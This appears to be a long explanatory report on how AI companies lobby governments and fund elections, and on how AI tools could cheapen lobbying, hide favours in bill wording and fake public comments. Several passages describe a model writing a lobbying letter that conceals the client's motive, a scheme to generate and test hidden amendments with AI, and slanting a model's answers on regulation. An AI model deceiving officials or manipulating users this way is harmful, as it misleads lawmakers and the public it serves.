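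The evidence that money matters is weakest for prominent votes, where legislators mostly follow their party and their constituents. Even on these votes, companies may do better when trying to stop a bill. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on the 2009 American climate bill, one of the most prominent of its time. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain, and the bill never became law. If the chemical maker had $3 million to spend on lobbying over new groundwater rules, it would probably do best by trying to stop them in committee. If the rules were going to pass anyway, it would do better to lobby over the wording of the exemptions than over the final vote.

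## How do AI companies try to influence governments, and has it worked?

AI companies could gain or lose a lot from a few government decisions, such as who may buy advanced chips, who pays if an AI system causes a disaster, and whether American states may pass their own AI laws. The companies have hired lobbyists, paid for election campaigns and given money to projects that President Trump favours. They don't always want the same outcome. OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back a campaign for light regulation, while Anthropic backs one for stricter rules.

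### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon was second among technology companies, with $17.9 million. Both lobby on many subjects besides AI. Companies that mainly build AI models spend much less, but their spending is growing faster. The table compares 2025 with the first half of 2026, using quarterly figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and, for Microsoft's first quarter, Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026).

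| Company | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Google | $13.1 million | $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any big technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that quarter, up 23 percent from the quarter before. That implies the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (Issue One, 2026) add up to $4.4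 million. The two groups evidently count different filings, so the $7.5 million shouldn't be added to the table.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found a much larger total, almost $130 million in fees to lobbying firms for AI-related work in 2025. This is the income of outside firms from all their clients, so it leaves out companies' own lobbyists, who do most of the lobbying at a company like Meta. It also overstates spending on AI lobbying, because a firm that lobbies for a client on AI, tax and trade reports a single fee, and Bloomberg Government counted all of it. Oprysko later reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the first analysis found for any quarter of that year, so the method seems to have changed.

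Even the larger figure is small next to the $5.33 billion of federal lobbying that LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* records for 2025, and smaller still next to what the companies are worth. OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), and each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025. This is an unusually large example of the Tullock paradox, the puzzle that companies spend so little on lobbying compared with what they can gain from it.

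The money mostly pays for lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Many have worked in government. LegiList shows earlier jobs for eight lobbyists in Anthropic's own filings, and all eight came from Congress or the executive branch. The research on lobbyists whose old bosses left the Senate found that clients pay more for such connections.

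The AI companies also have opponents who can afford lobbyists. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. It wants to stop AI developers from weakening copyright, and its chief executive told Bloomberg Government that the administration had been moving toward its position.

### What did the lobbying buy?

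Nvidia seems to have had the most success. It raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times. The government had been blocking sales of its best chips to China, which cost the company an estimated $50 billion. Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025, and relaxed it much further in December. It would be a mistake to credit lobbying with the whole change, as people did with the 2004 tax holiday, and calculate a return of about 10,000 to one by dividing $50 billion by $4.9 million. Some officials thought that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Huang might also have got the meetings without any registered lobbyists, because he runs the world's most valuable company.

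By contrast, Anthropic's trouble with the government probably caused much of its lobbying. Its lobbying reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, and that June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took its models offline, according to Axios. The company had also been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its technology since early that year.

Some of the most valuable lobbying is over single clauses in a bill. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, says that Meta tried to insert language into a child safety bill to give the industry immunity from thousands of lawsuits. If that is true, those few lines would have been worth far more than Meta's lobbying budget.

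### Brussels

The European Union has a broad AI law, the AI Act of 2024, so companies there lobby over how strict its rules are and when they take effect. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta was again the largest spender, at about €10 million. The estimate relies on what companies declare in the EU's lobbying register, and like the American totals it covers much more than AI.

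In 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose models should not count as "high-risk" in themselves, TIME reported the following year. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. Later that year France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. Two promising AI companies, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, were lobbying against such rules.

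The final Act included rules for these models anyway, though they were lighter than Parliament had wanted. Companies did better on timing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, as many companies had asked. But several governments had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready.

### Who decides what the problem is?

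A company has less need to win a vote if officials already see the issue as it does. For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which questions officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information.

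These counts measure what experts worried about and can't show how often capture happens. The interviews also took place before AI companies and their backers had spent heavily on American elections, so a similar study today might rank the channels differently.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use protective technology to avoid regulation. For example, some companies train models on data that never leaves users' phones. This protects privacy, but it also lets a company argue that it doesn't collect the data and that some privacy rules therefore don't apply to it. Similarly, a company that designs its own safety tests may persuade regulators to adopt those tests, or to rely on voluntary ones, instead of imposing stricter rules. The paper is stronger on how this could work than on how often it happens. A safety test that suits the company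 that designed it can still find real dangers, and regulators with no tests of their own may welcome it.

AI companies probably appeal to the race with China more than to any other argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. OpenAI warned the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine who won. Abiri argues that a lead gained by deregulating won't last, because rivals copy advances within months, and that the belief survives because it suits companies and politicians. The first point is stronger, because companies can sincerely hold a belief that suits them, and many officials who have never met an AI lobbyist fear China.

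Formal channels may matter less than these general ideas. Tran and colleagues found little sign of capture in public comments on AI rules, but an agency has already decided what to ask by the time comments arrive.

### Gifts to the president's projects

Besides paying lobbyists and donating to candidates, AI companies and their executives have funded projects and groups tied to Trump. Meta, Google, Amazon and Nvidia each gave $1 million to the committee that paid for his inauguration in January 2025, and Altman gave $1 million of his own. Federal law doesn't limit such gifts, and according to Campaign Legal Center, Trump dropped the custom of capping them. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft later pledged money for a new White House ballroom. Alphabet's share came from a settlement in which YouTube agreed to pay $22 million towards the ballroom to end Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of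 his account. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

Altman said he was eager to support Trump's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Brockman told WIRED that his political gifts served OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. The White House denied that the ballroom gifts created a conflict of interest, and said the same critics would have complained if taxpayers had paid.

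Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money, calls the inaugural fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery", but nobody has shown a bargain over an official act, which a bribe requires. Several donors got policies they wanted, but the administration had promised many of those policies before the gifts, so the timing doesn't show a bargain either. Meta donated, yet the Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that it would appeal its defeat in a monopoly case against the company, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

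The gifts fit Lessig's account of corruption better. A company that thinks all its rivals have given may give just to avoid standing out, and an official may treat donors a little better without anyone mentioning a favour.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states have written their own. Many AI companies want Congress to override these state laws, a step lawyers call pre-emption. They argue that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for small companies. Critics answer that overriding state laws without replacing them would leave AI companies with hardly any rules.

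In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban was one provision in Trump's enormous tax and spending bill, where few voters would have noticed it. Issue One reported that the big technology companies pushed for the ban. Anthropic also lobbied on the bill's AI provisions, according to Axios (2025), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued against the ban.

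By the time the bill reached the Senate, Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and child safety groups had publicly opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, feared it would undo her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Supporters tried again at the end of the year, with the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December Trump instead signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Raw Story that the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". But a president can't repeal state laws, and that same month New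 York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, but states kept working on their own. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI's bill would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents that could become catastrophes. In November 2026 the largest pro-industry super PAC network was still campaigning for a single set of national rules to replace state laws.

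OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all openly opposed state regulation, and the idea of banning it would probably not have got so far without them. They outspent nearly everyone on the other side but did not get a statute. Their best result was the executive order, which needed only the president's agreement, while a law needs a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

Even the order is hard to credit to lobbying alone. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was a technology investor, and Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, also advised the president. They may have persuaded Trump, or Trump may have chosen them because he already agreed with them. The same difficulty arose with the two lawyers who moved from industry to the EPA's air office.

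The history fits Culpepper's view of business power quite well. The industry did best while the ban was one line in a huge bill, and lost almost every vote once people were arguing about it on television. But this is only one case, and the Senate might have dropped the ban for other reasons, including doubts about whether its budget rules allowed it.

Stricter rules can also serve a company's interests. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulations because it created them. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, said of such rules, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). But this objection is much weaker for the New York law and similar ones, which apply only to the largest developers and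 not to their small rivals. Anthropic would still gain if the rules slowed OpenAI down more than they slowed Anthropic.

### Copying the cryptocurrency industry

A month after the Senate vote, AI investors and executives launched a super PAC network called Leading the Future. They copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had used in the 2024 elections.

Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent heavily against a few opponents and gave smaller amounts to friendly candidates in both parties. Its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. In 2024 it spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said afterwards that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". If other members of Congress believe this, the industry can influence hundreds of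 them by spending enough to defeat one.

Spending on candidates who are likely to win also makes the industry look more powerful than it is. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90 percent chance of victory in 2024.

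Leading the Future started with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans are also among its largest donors. The network wants light regulation and national rules that override state rules. It has separate arms for Republicans and Democrats.

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later. It wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. But a gift restricted in this way can still free up other donors' money for campaigns. Earle reported that Public First Action passed $3 million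 to a PAC supporting a candidate in New York. If Anthropic's condition covered both its gifts, that $3 million must have come from someone else. Anthropic also has a conventional PAC, which gives to both parties.

Meta has concentrated on the states, where most AI laws are written. It set aside $65 million for 2026 to help elect state politicians friendly to AI, and split the money among several committees, some supporting Republicans and others Democrats. The federal totals don't include this money. State campaigns cost much less than federal ones, so it could have more effect than the same amount spent on congressional races.

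According to Campaign Legal Center, AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 elections. Stan puts the AI super PACs' spending at $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the donated money was still unspent, and some went to nonprofits that do other things, so the gap between the two figures isn't necessarily hidden campaigning.

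### The New York primary

The biggest fight was over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, where the June 2026 primary effectively chose the next member of Congress. Leading the Future's first target was one of the candidates, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First in his favour. Some of the attacks concerned his earlier job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than AI regulation.

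Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept Bores out of Congress but still got a critic, while Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much. Bores might have lost even without any of this spending, since he faced strong opponents in a crowded race.

Legislators elsewhere could conclude from this case that sponsoring an AI bill may bring $8 million of attacks but also $15 million of support, which Fairshake's opponents never had. Because the AI industry is split, its threats are less one-sided than the cryptocurrency industry's were, and a politician who expects help from one side has less reason to fear the other.

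### The November 2026 elections

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. According to White, whose figures are the most widely quoted, the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million in all, and by the morning after the election the side their groups backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner. But most of that money came from cryptocurrency. The table uses White's figures to separate the two industries.

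| Race | AI money | Cryptocurrency money | Result for the side it backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | None listed | Over $64 million | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million | None listed | Lost |
| Wisconsin, 1st District | None listed | $1.9 million | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million | $810,000 | Lost |
| Texas, Senate | None listed | $1.4 million | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 | $200,000 | Lost |
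| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 | $700,000 | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 | None listed | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 | None listed | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for and $612,000 against the Republican | None listed | Mixed |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 | $13.9 million | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $1.6 million | None listed | Won |

AI groups spent about $7 million in the nine defeats, including some on primaries earlier in the year, and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly ten times as much. Most of the cryptocurrency money went to Ohio, where Brown ran again and won this time. In Colorado, the money behind the winner came from the side that wants more regulation, so Leading the Future would hardly count that result as a success.

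AI groups mostly stayed out of close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its one large bet was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million according to Stan, though White gives a somewhat lower figure. The Democrat there called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

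### How much do the defeats matter?

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results seem to support him, but only weakly. Nearly all the losing candidates were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so one national swing could explain most of the defeats. Nobody knows how much worse those candidates would have done without the money. With so few AI-funded contests, even spending that gained every candidate two points might have produced a similar record.

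It is equally hard to tell whether the industry's spending caused its successes. On election night, White's *Election results* listed 88 seats where cryptocurrency and AI groups had spent money in the primaries. The groups had got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent. But a group that backs popular incumbents will have a similar success rate even if its money has no effect.

Companies still have good reasons to spend money on a candidate who is going to win. The winner will vote on AI bills, and may sit on the committee that drafts them. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, members of Congress gave donors meetings with more senior people, and that access did not depend on a close election. Primaries for safe seats are also a cheaper place to change who gets elected, because fewer people vote in them and voters can't choose between the candidates by party. If the AI industry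 gets its influence in these ways, how many of its candidates win in November matters less than what the winners do in 2027. Researchers could test whether those members support pre-emption more often than similar members who got no money, though a difference could partly reflect the industry's choice to support people who already agreed with it.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to judge, because a frightened legislator doesn't introduce a bill. White argues that much of Fairshake's power depended on fear and that Brown's victory has reduced it. Leading the Future probably has the same problem, and it ended the campaign with only a little over $20 million. It could quickly raise more, since its main donors are very rich. Attacks might also backfire now that a candidate can use AI money as an insult, as the Democrat in South Carolina did.

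Members of Congress have continued to propose AI legislation, introducing at least 99 bills by October 2026, about half of them meant to reduce AI's harms, according to a count cited by Project On Government Oversight. But a member can introduce a bill at little risk if everyone expects it to die in committee. The industry's money may matter more when a committee chair decides which bills get a hearing, and Leading the Future could influence that decision without winning an election.

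## Can AI make lobbying cheaper and harder to notice?

AI companies have mostly lobbied as other companies do, using well-connected people and large sums of money. But any company can now use AI to do part of the work, which could lead companies to pursue smaller favours that currently cost too much to lobby for. By Kang's estimates, a $3 million campaign for the chemical maker's solvent ban would bring the company only $1.2 million on average. If AI cut the campaign's cost by more than 60 percent, the company would profit on average, and so would companies seeking many other favours of that size.

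AI can cut the cost of some lobbying tasks more than others. Lobbyists monitor bills, predict votes, identify who has influence, draft amendments, prepare arguments for each office and follow up. AI can do much of the reading and writing, but it is far less useful for getting a meeting.

### Monitoring bills

Congress and the state legislatures produce far more bills than anyone can read, so companies pay people to spot the few that affect them. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was an early test of whether AI could do this. Nay gave an OpenAI model a bill's summary and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill might be relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases, compared with 70.9 percent for always answering no and 52.2 percent for the previous OpenAI model.

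*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which groups an AI policy would affect and whether each would gain or lose. A small model trained on earlier policies beat much larger models without that training. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.62 for identifying the affected groups and 0.85 for predicting whether they would gain or lose. For individual organisations, which matter more to a lobbyist, the best version scored only 0.69 on the second task. All these models were old by 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

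Companies can already buy such monitoring. Fed10, a start-up founded by three former lobbyists, advertises AI agents that watch every bill in the United States, according to Altss' *Fed10*. GovBuddy (2026), which sells a similar tool, claims that tasks which took a senior employee two or three hours now take 45 seconds. These are sellers' claims, though they are plausible for work that is mostly reading. But monitoring was already the cheap part of lobbying. Lobbyit offers monitoring from $995 and lobbying from $2,500 a month, according to its *Lobbying Firm for Startups*.

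### Predicting votes

A lobbyist who can predict how members will vote can concentrate on the undecided. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had AI models play 710 members of the European Parliament and predict how they had voted on 47 proposals in 2024. The best model scored 0.793, while always guessing yes would have scored 0.666. It did worst with parties at the political extremes and almost never predicted an abstention, and lobbyists would most want help with hard cases like these. The best guide to a member's vote was their national party, which a lobbyist can look up without AI.

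Le and colleagues tried to predict whether 99 bills would pass. A model given only the text scored 0.80. A simple rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress, where most bills die, scored 0.86. When the model was also given information about earlier events connected with the bills, it scored 0.89.

GovBuddy's *Control the Legislative Process Before It Controls You* promises to predict votes with 95 percent accuracy. That figure means little without a comparison, because if members follow their party on 95 percent of votes, anyone with a list of members' parties could match it.

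A company might also want to rehearse a campaign before paying for it. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated parliament in which AI agents play legislators, officials and interest groups, and the groups brief legislators and offer them contributions. But the researchers had to guess how much legislators care about their districts and their parties, and chose weights of 70 and 30 percent, so a company using the simulation would be relying on those guesses.

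### Finding out who matters

In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* (2021), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed treating a legislature as a network of legislators, lobbyists and voters, linked by their relationships. A model trained on such networks might infer a senator's unstated position from the positions of people close to her, or identify someone through whom a company could reach her.

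Much of the public data is now easy to search. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes CongressRA, an AI agent that looks up members' committee seats, voting records and success at passing bills. It can also search summaries of more than 80,000 bills. It was designed for scholars, but a lobbyist would ask many of the same questions.

Such a tool would miss whatever isn't on record, including former officials who join lobbying firms without registering. Gongwer, a news service that covers state politics, advises lobbyists to rely on what machines can't copy, such as their contacts, reputation and sense of when to hold back.

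### How a changed definition moves money

The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term microlegislation for small changes to a legal text that greatly benefit one party and are hard for others to notice. Suppose the groundwater clause covers any plant that stores more than 50,000 gallons of solvent "in its tanks". The chemical maker has 20 such plants, and testing would cost $2 million a year at each, or $40 million in total. Its lobbyist suggests changing "in its tanks" to "in any one tank" and says this will make the rule easier to enforce.

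The new wording exempts 17 of the plants because none of their tanks holds more than 40,000 gallons, which saves the company $34 million a year. A rival that keeps the same amount of solvent in one big tank still has to pay. Nobody could work this out from the bill without knowing the size of the company's tanks.

*How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. The bill appealed to people who cared about privacy, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it, and they wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. A bill's definitions can also favour large companies, whether or not anyone intends it. Dickinson argues that early drafts of California's 2018 privacy law defined "personal information" so broadly that they threatened many small advertising companies, while the dominant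 platforms could still argue that the law didn't cover what they did.

McKay studied 564 amendments that a Senate committee considered for President Obama's health care bill in 2009. Some came directly from lobbyists' comments. An amendment was more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to senators on the committee. As in other studies of donations, this may be because the groups gave to senators who already agreed with them.

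### Could AI search for hidden favours?

Schneier and Sanders think AI could automate microlegislation. One program would write millions of possible amendments and estimate whether a reader would notice what each one did. A second would calculate how much each was worth to the client, and a third would plan how to get the best ones passed. A company could run these programs on many bills at once, including in state legislatures and city councils that its lobbyists now ignore. Schneier and Sanders called this hypothetical in 2023, and there is still no documented case of a company doing it.

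It is now much easier to write amendments than to judge which ones would be valuable. Suppose a program tries a million changes, of which 100 would be valuable. Even if it rejects 99 percent of the others, it will recommend about 10,000 worthless ones, which the company's lawyers will have to sort through. Judging a change is much easier when the company has exact records. With a list of its own tanks, for example, it could calculate almost immediately what the new definition was worth.

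The company could also check how well a change was hidden by asking several AI models to summarise the bill with and without it. If the summaries matched, a legislator's aide who relied on such summaries would probably miss the change.

*AI-Generated Law* (2025) adds that AI can write separate rules for thousands of special cases, which would leave many more places to hide a favour. But it also points out that drafting rarely holds up a law, since people still have to bargain over the content and vote on it.

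### Arguments, meetings and follow-up

Nay also had the model write a letter on behalf of Alkermes, a drug company, to the sponsor of a bill that would have had Medicare negotiate drug prices. The letter praised the bill. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and that the letter should hide this motive. The next letter still praised the bill, but included a request that negotiators consider the cost of research, manufacturing and marketing. Current models need less guidance and can write a different letter to every member of Congress in minutes.

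Better letters may not change much, however. In one of Le and colleagues' experiments, AI agents played organisations that had received proposals from one another. They took the proposed action in 5.8 percent of cases without hearing the other side's pitch, and in 35.5 percent after hearing it. When the researchers simply listed the action as an option, the agents took it in 40.5 percent of cases. Senators may respond differently, but much of the value of a lobbyist's visit may also come from bringing an idea to their attention, which requires access to them.

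Companies that sell AI seem to think human lobbyists still matter. Locke calls itself the first "AI-native" government affairs firm, but it pairs its AI agents with human lobbyists, according to Y Combinator's *Locke*. Coretsu, a start-up that sells AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mehlman Consulting.

AI can track what a lobbyist has promised each office and draft the next message. But an aide who acts on a false claim may embarrass her boss, so she has reason to prefer a lobbyist who has been reliable before and will want her help again.

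AI could also keep some lobbying out of public records. American law treats someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying, including preparation, takes up at least 20 percent of their working time. Suppose an employee of the chemical maker works 40 hours a week and spends two of them talking to officials and eight preparing. That is 25 percent of her time, so she counts as a lobbyist. If AI cuts her preparation to four hours and she spends the time saved on other work, she falls to 15 percent and no longer counts, although she talks to officials as much as before.

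### Lawmakers who use AI

Legislators are starting to use the same tools. In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to write an ordinance about water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and the other councillors did not know when they voted that AI had written it. It is the first enacted law known to have been written by AI. According to Legis1, the US House planned to make Microsoft's Copilot available to up to 6,000 of its staff. Y Combinator's *Caucus* describes a start-up that sells AI agents to congressional offices.

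McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative with no paid staff, for *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Priestley uses AI to summarise bills, compare other states' laws and suggest changes to her drafts. She said policy staff were worried that lobbyists might give a committee amendments written by AI, which could then become law without a lawyer reading them, but she knew of no case of this happening. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, several lobbyists said they would resist using AI to write legislative text.

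Legislators with few staff have long depended on lobbyists to draft legislation. In a summary of their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) for Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0*, Schneier and Sanders say that using an AI tool is increasingly just as easy. AI could therefore weaken lobbyists by replacing a service that makes legislators welcome them. But *Rewiring Democracy* also argues that AI magnifies the power of whoever uses it, and Sanders told Jacobsen (2025), in an interview with the same title, that powerful people are better placed to benefit.

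Virginia Eubanks, who reviewed the book for Nature in *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025), wrote that it rests on the "thorny premise" that democracy is an information system. Her objection matters for lobbying because a senator who understands the groundwater clause may still delete it out of fear of a super PAC.

Lawmakers could also use AI to look for hidden clauses. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, suggest that AI could catch inconsistent wording, such as an insurance bill that repeats a list of disasters but omits one of them in one place. They also cite research finding that major American laws were 65 percent more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Longer and more detailed bills would contain more wording for AI to check.

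An AI model might flag "in any one tank" as a narrower definition, but without data about tanks it couldn't tell who would benefit. The rival with one big tank has that data and a good reason to complain, but the people who drink the groundwater probably don't have the data. Even the rival may be too late if the clause appears in a thousand-page budget bill just before the vote.

### Who gains?

If small groups lose mainly because they can't afford enough staff to do the reading and writing, cheap AI should help them most. Suppose the people who drink the groundwater have an association with one employee. With AI, she could follow every bill in the state, as the chemical maker's ten employees already can. Nay made a similar argument about nonprofits, although he thought campaign donations were arguably more influential than anything a language model could write.

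AI helps people less when they have no association to lobby for them. With AI, a customer might write to her senator about the solvent ban in one minute instead of ten, but she would still have only a dollar at stake.

Senators also still have limited time. If every group can send a well-researched brief, a senator may rely more on people she already knows, which would make connections more valuable. Agencies could face a similar problem if people use AI to flood them with comments. Schneier and Sanders expected in 2023 that AI would mostly strengthen those who already had access and money, because it could not provide either.

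Companies that build AI may have a further advantage, because they can use unreleased models and they also supply the tools that lawmakers use. Priestley worries that a company could shape a model's answers to suit its views on regulation. When she asked about the harms of AI, the model gave her evidence of them, but one user's questions can't rule out a subtler slant.

For now, AI seems most likely to even out lobbying power in monitoring and routine drafting, where the tools are cheap and almost anyone can use them. Large companies will probably keep their lead in work that depends on private data and access to officials.

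### What evidence would settle it?

Lobbying reports don't show who uses AI, so researchers would have to look for its effects. They could repeat the study of how much revenue lobbyists lost when their former bosses left the Senate. If AI makes research and drafting cheap, clients should now be paying mostly for connections, so the loss should be larger than in the original study.

Schneier and Sanders cite a study which found that the state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. If AI makes legislators less dependent on lobbyists, copying from lobbyists should decline faster in states that give legislators good AI tools than in similar states that don't.

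Researchers could give AI tools and training to a randomly chosen half of a few hundred small nonprofits, then count the meetings and amendments each half obtained. If the groups with the tools got more meetings but no more amendments, lack of access would not be the only thing holding them back.

Researchers could also add clauses like the one about tanks to old bills and ask legislative staff to find them, with and without AI. If AI helped staff find most of the clauses from the text alone, companies would find it harder to hide favours. If staff found them only when they also had the companies' private data, the companies would keep much of their advantage however good the lawmakers' AI became.

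## Can AI fake public support or change voters' minds?

A lobbyist who claims that the public supports a company is more convincing with a pile of letters to show officials. Astroturfing is paid activity made to look like spontaneous public support, and AI can now write the letters used for it. AI may also be able to persuade real voters to agree with the company, which would be a bigger achievement because officials would then face opinions that people actually held.

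### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Internal documents described its aim as "volume and intellectual cover" for the FCC's chairman. The contractors copied names and addresses from their own files while claiming to have signed up real supporters, and one used data stolen in a breach. Five years before ChatGPT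 was released, another had a text-generation program write over a million comments, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*.

A 19-year-old in California, working alone, submitted 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, nearly as many as the industry's campaign had submitted. The FCC repealed the rules, but its chairman already wanted to, so the comments probably didn't change the result.

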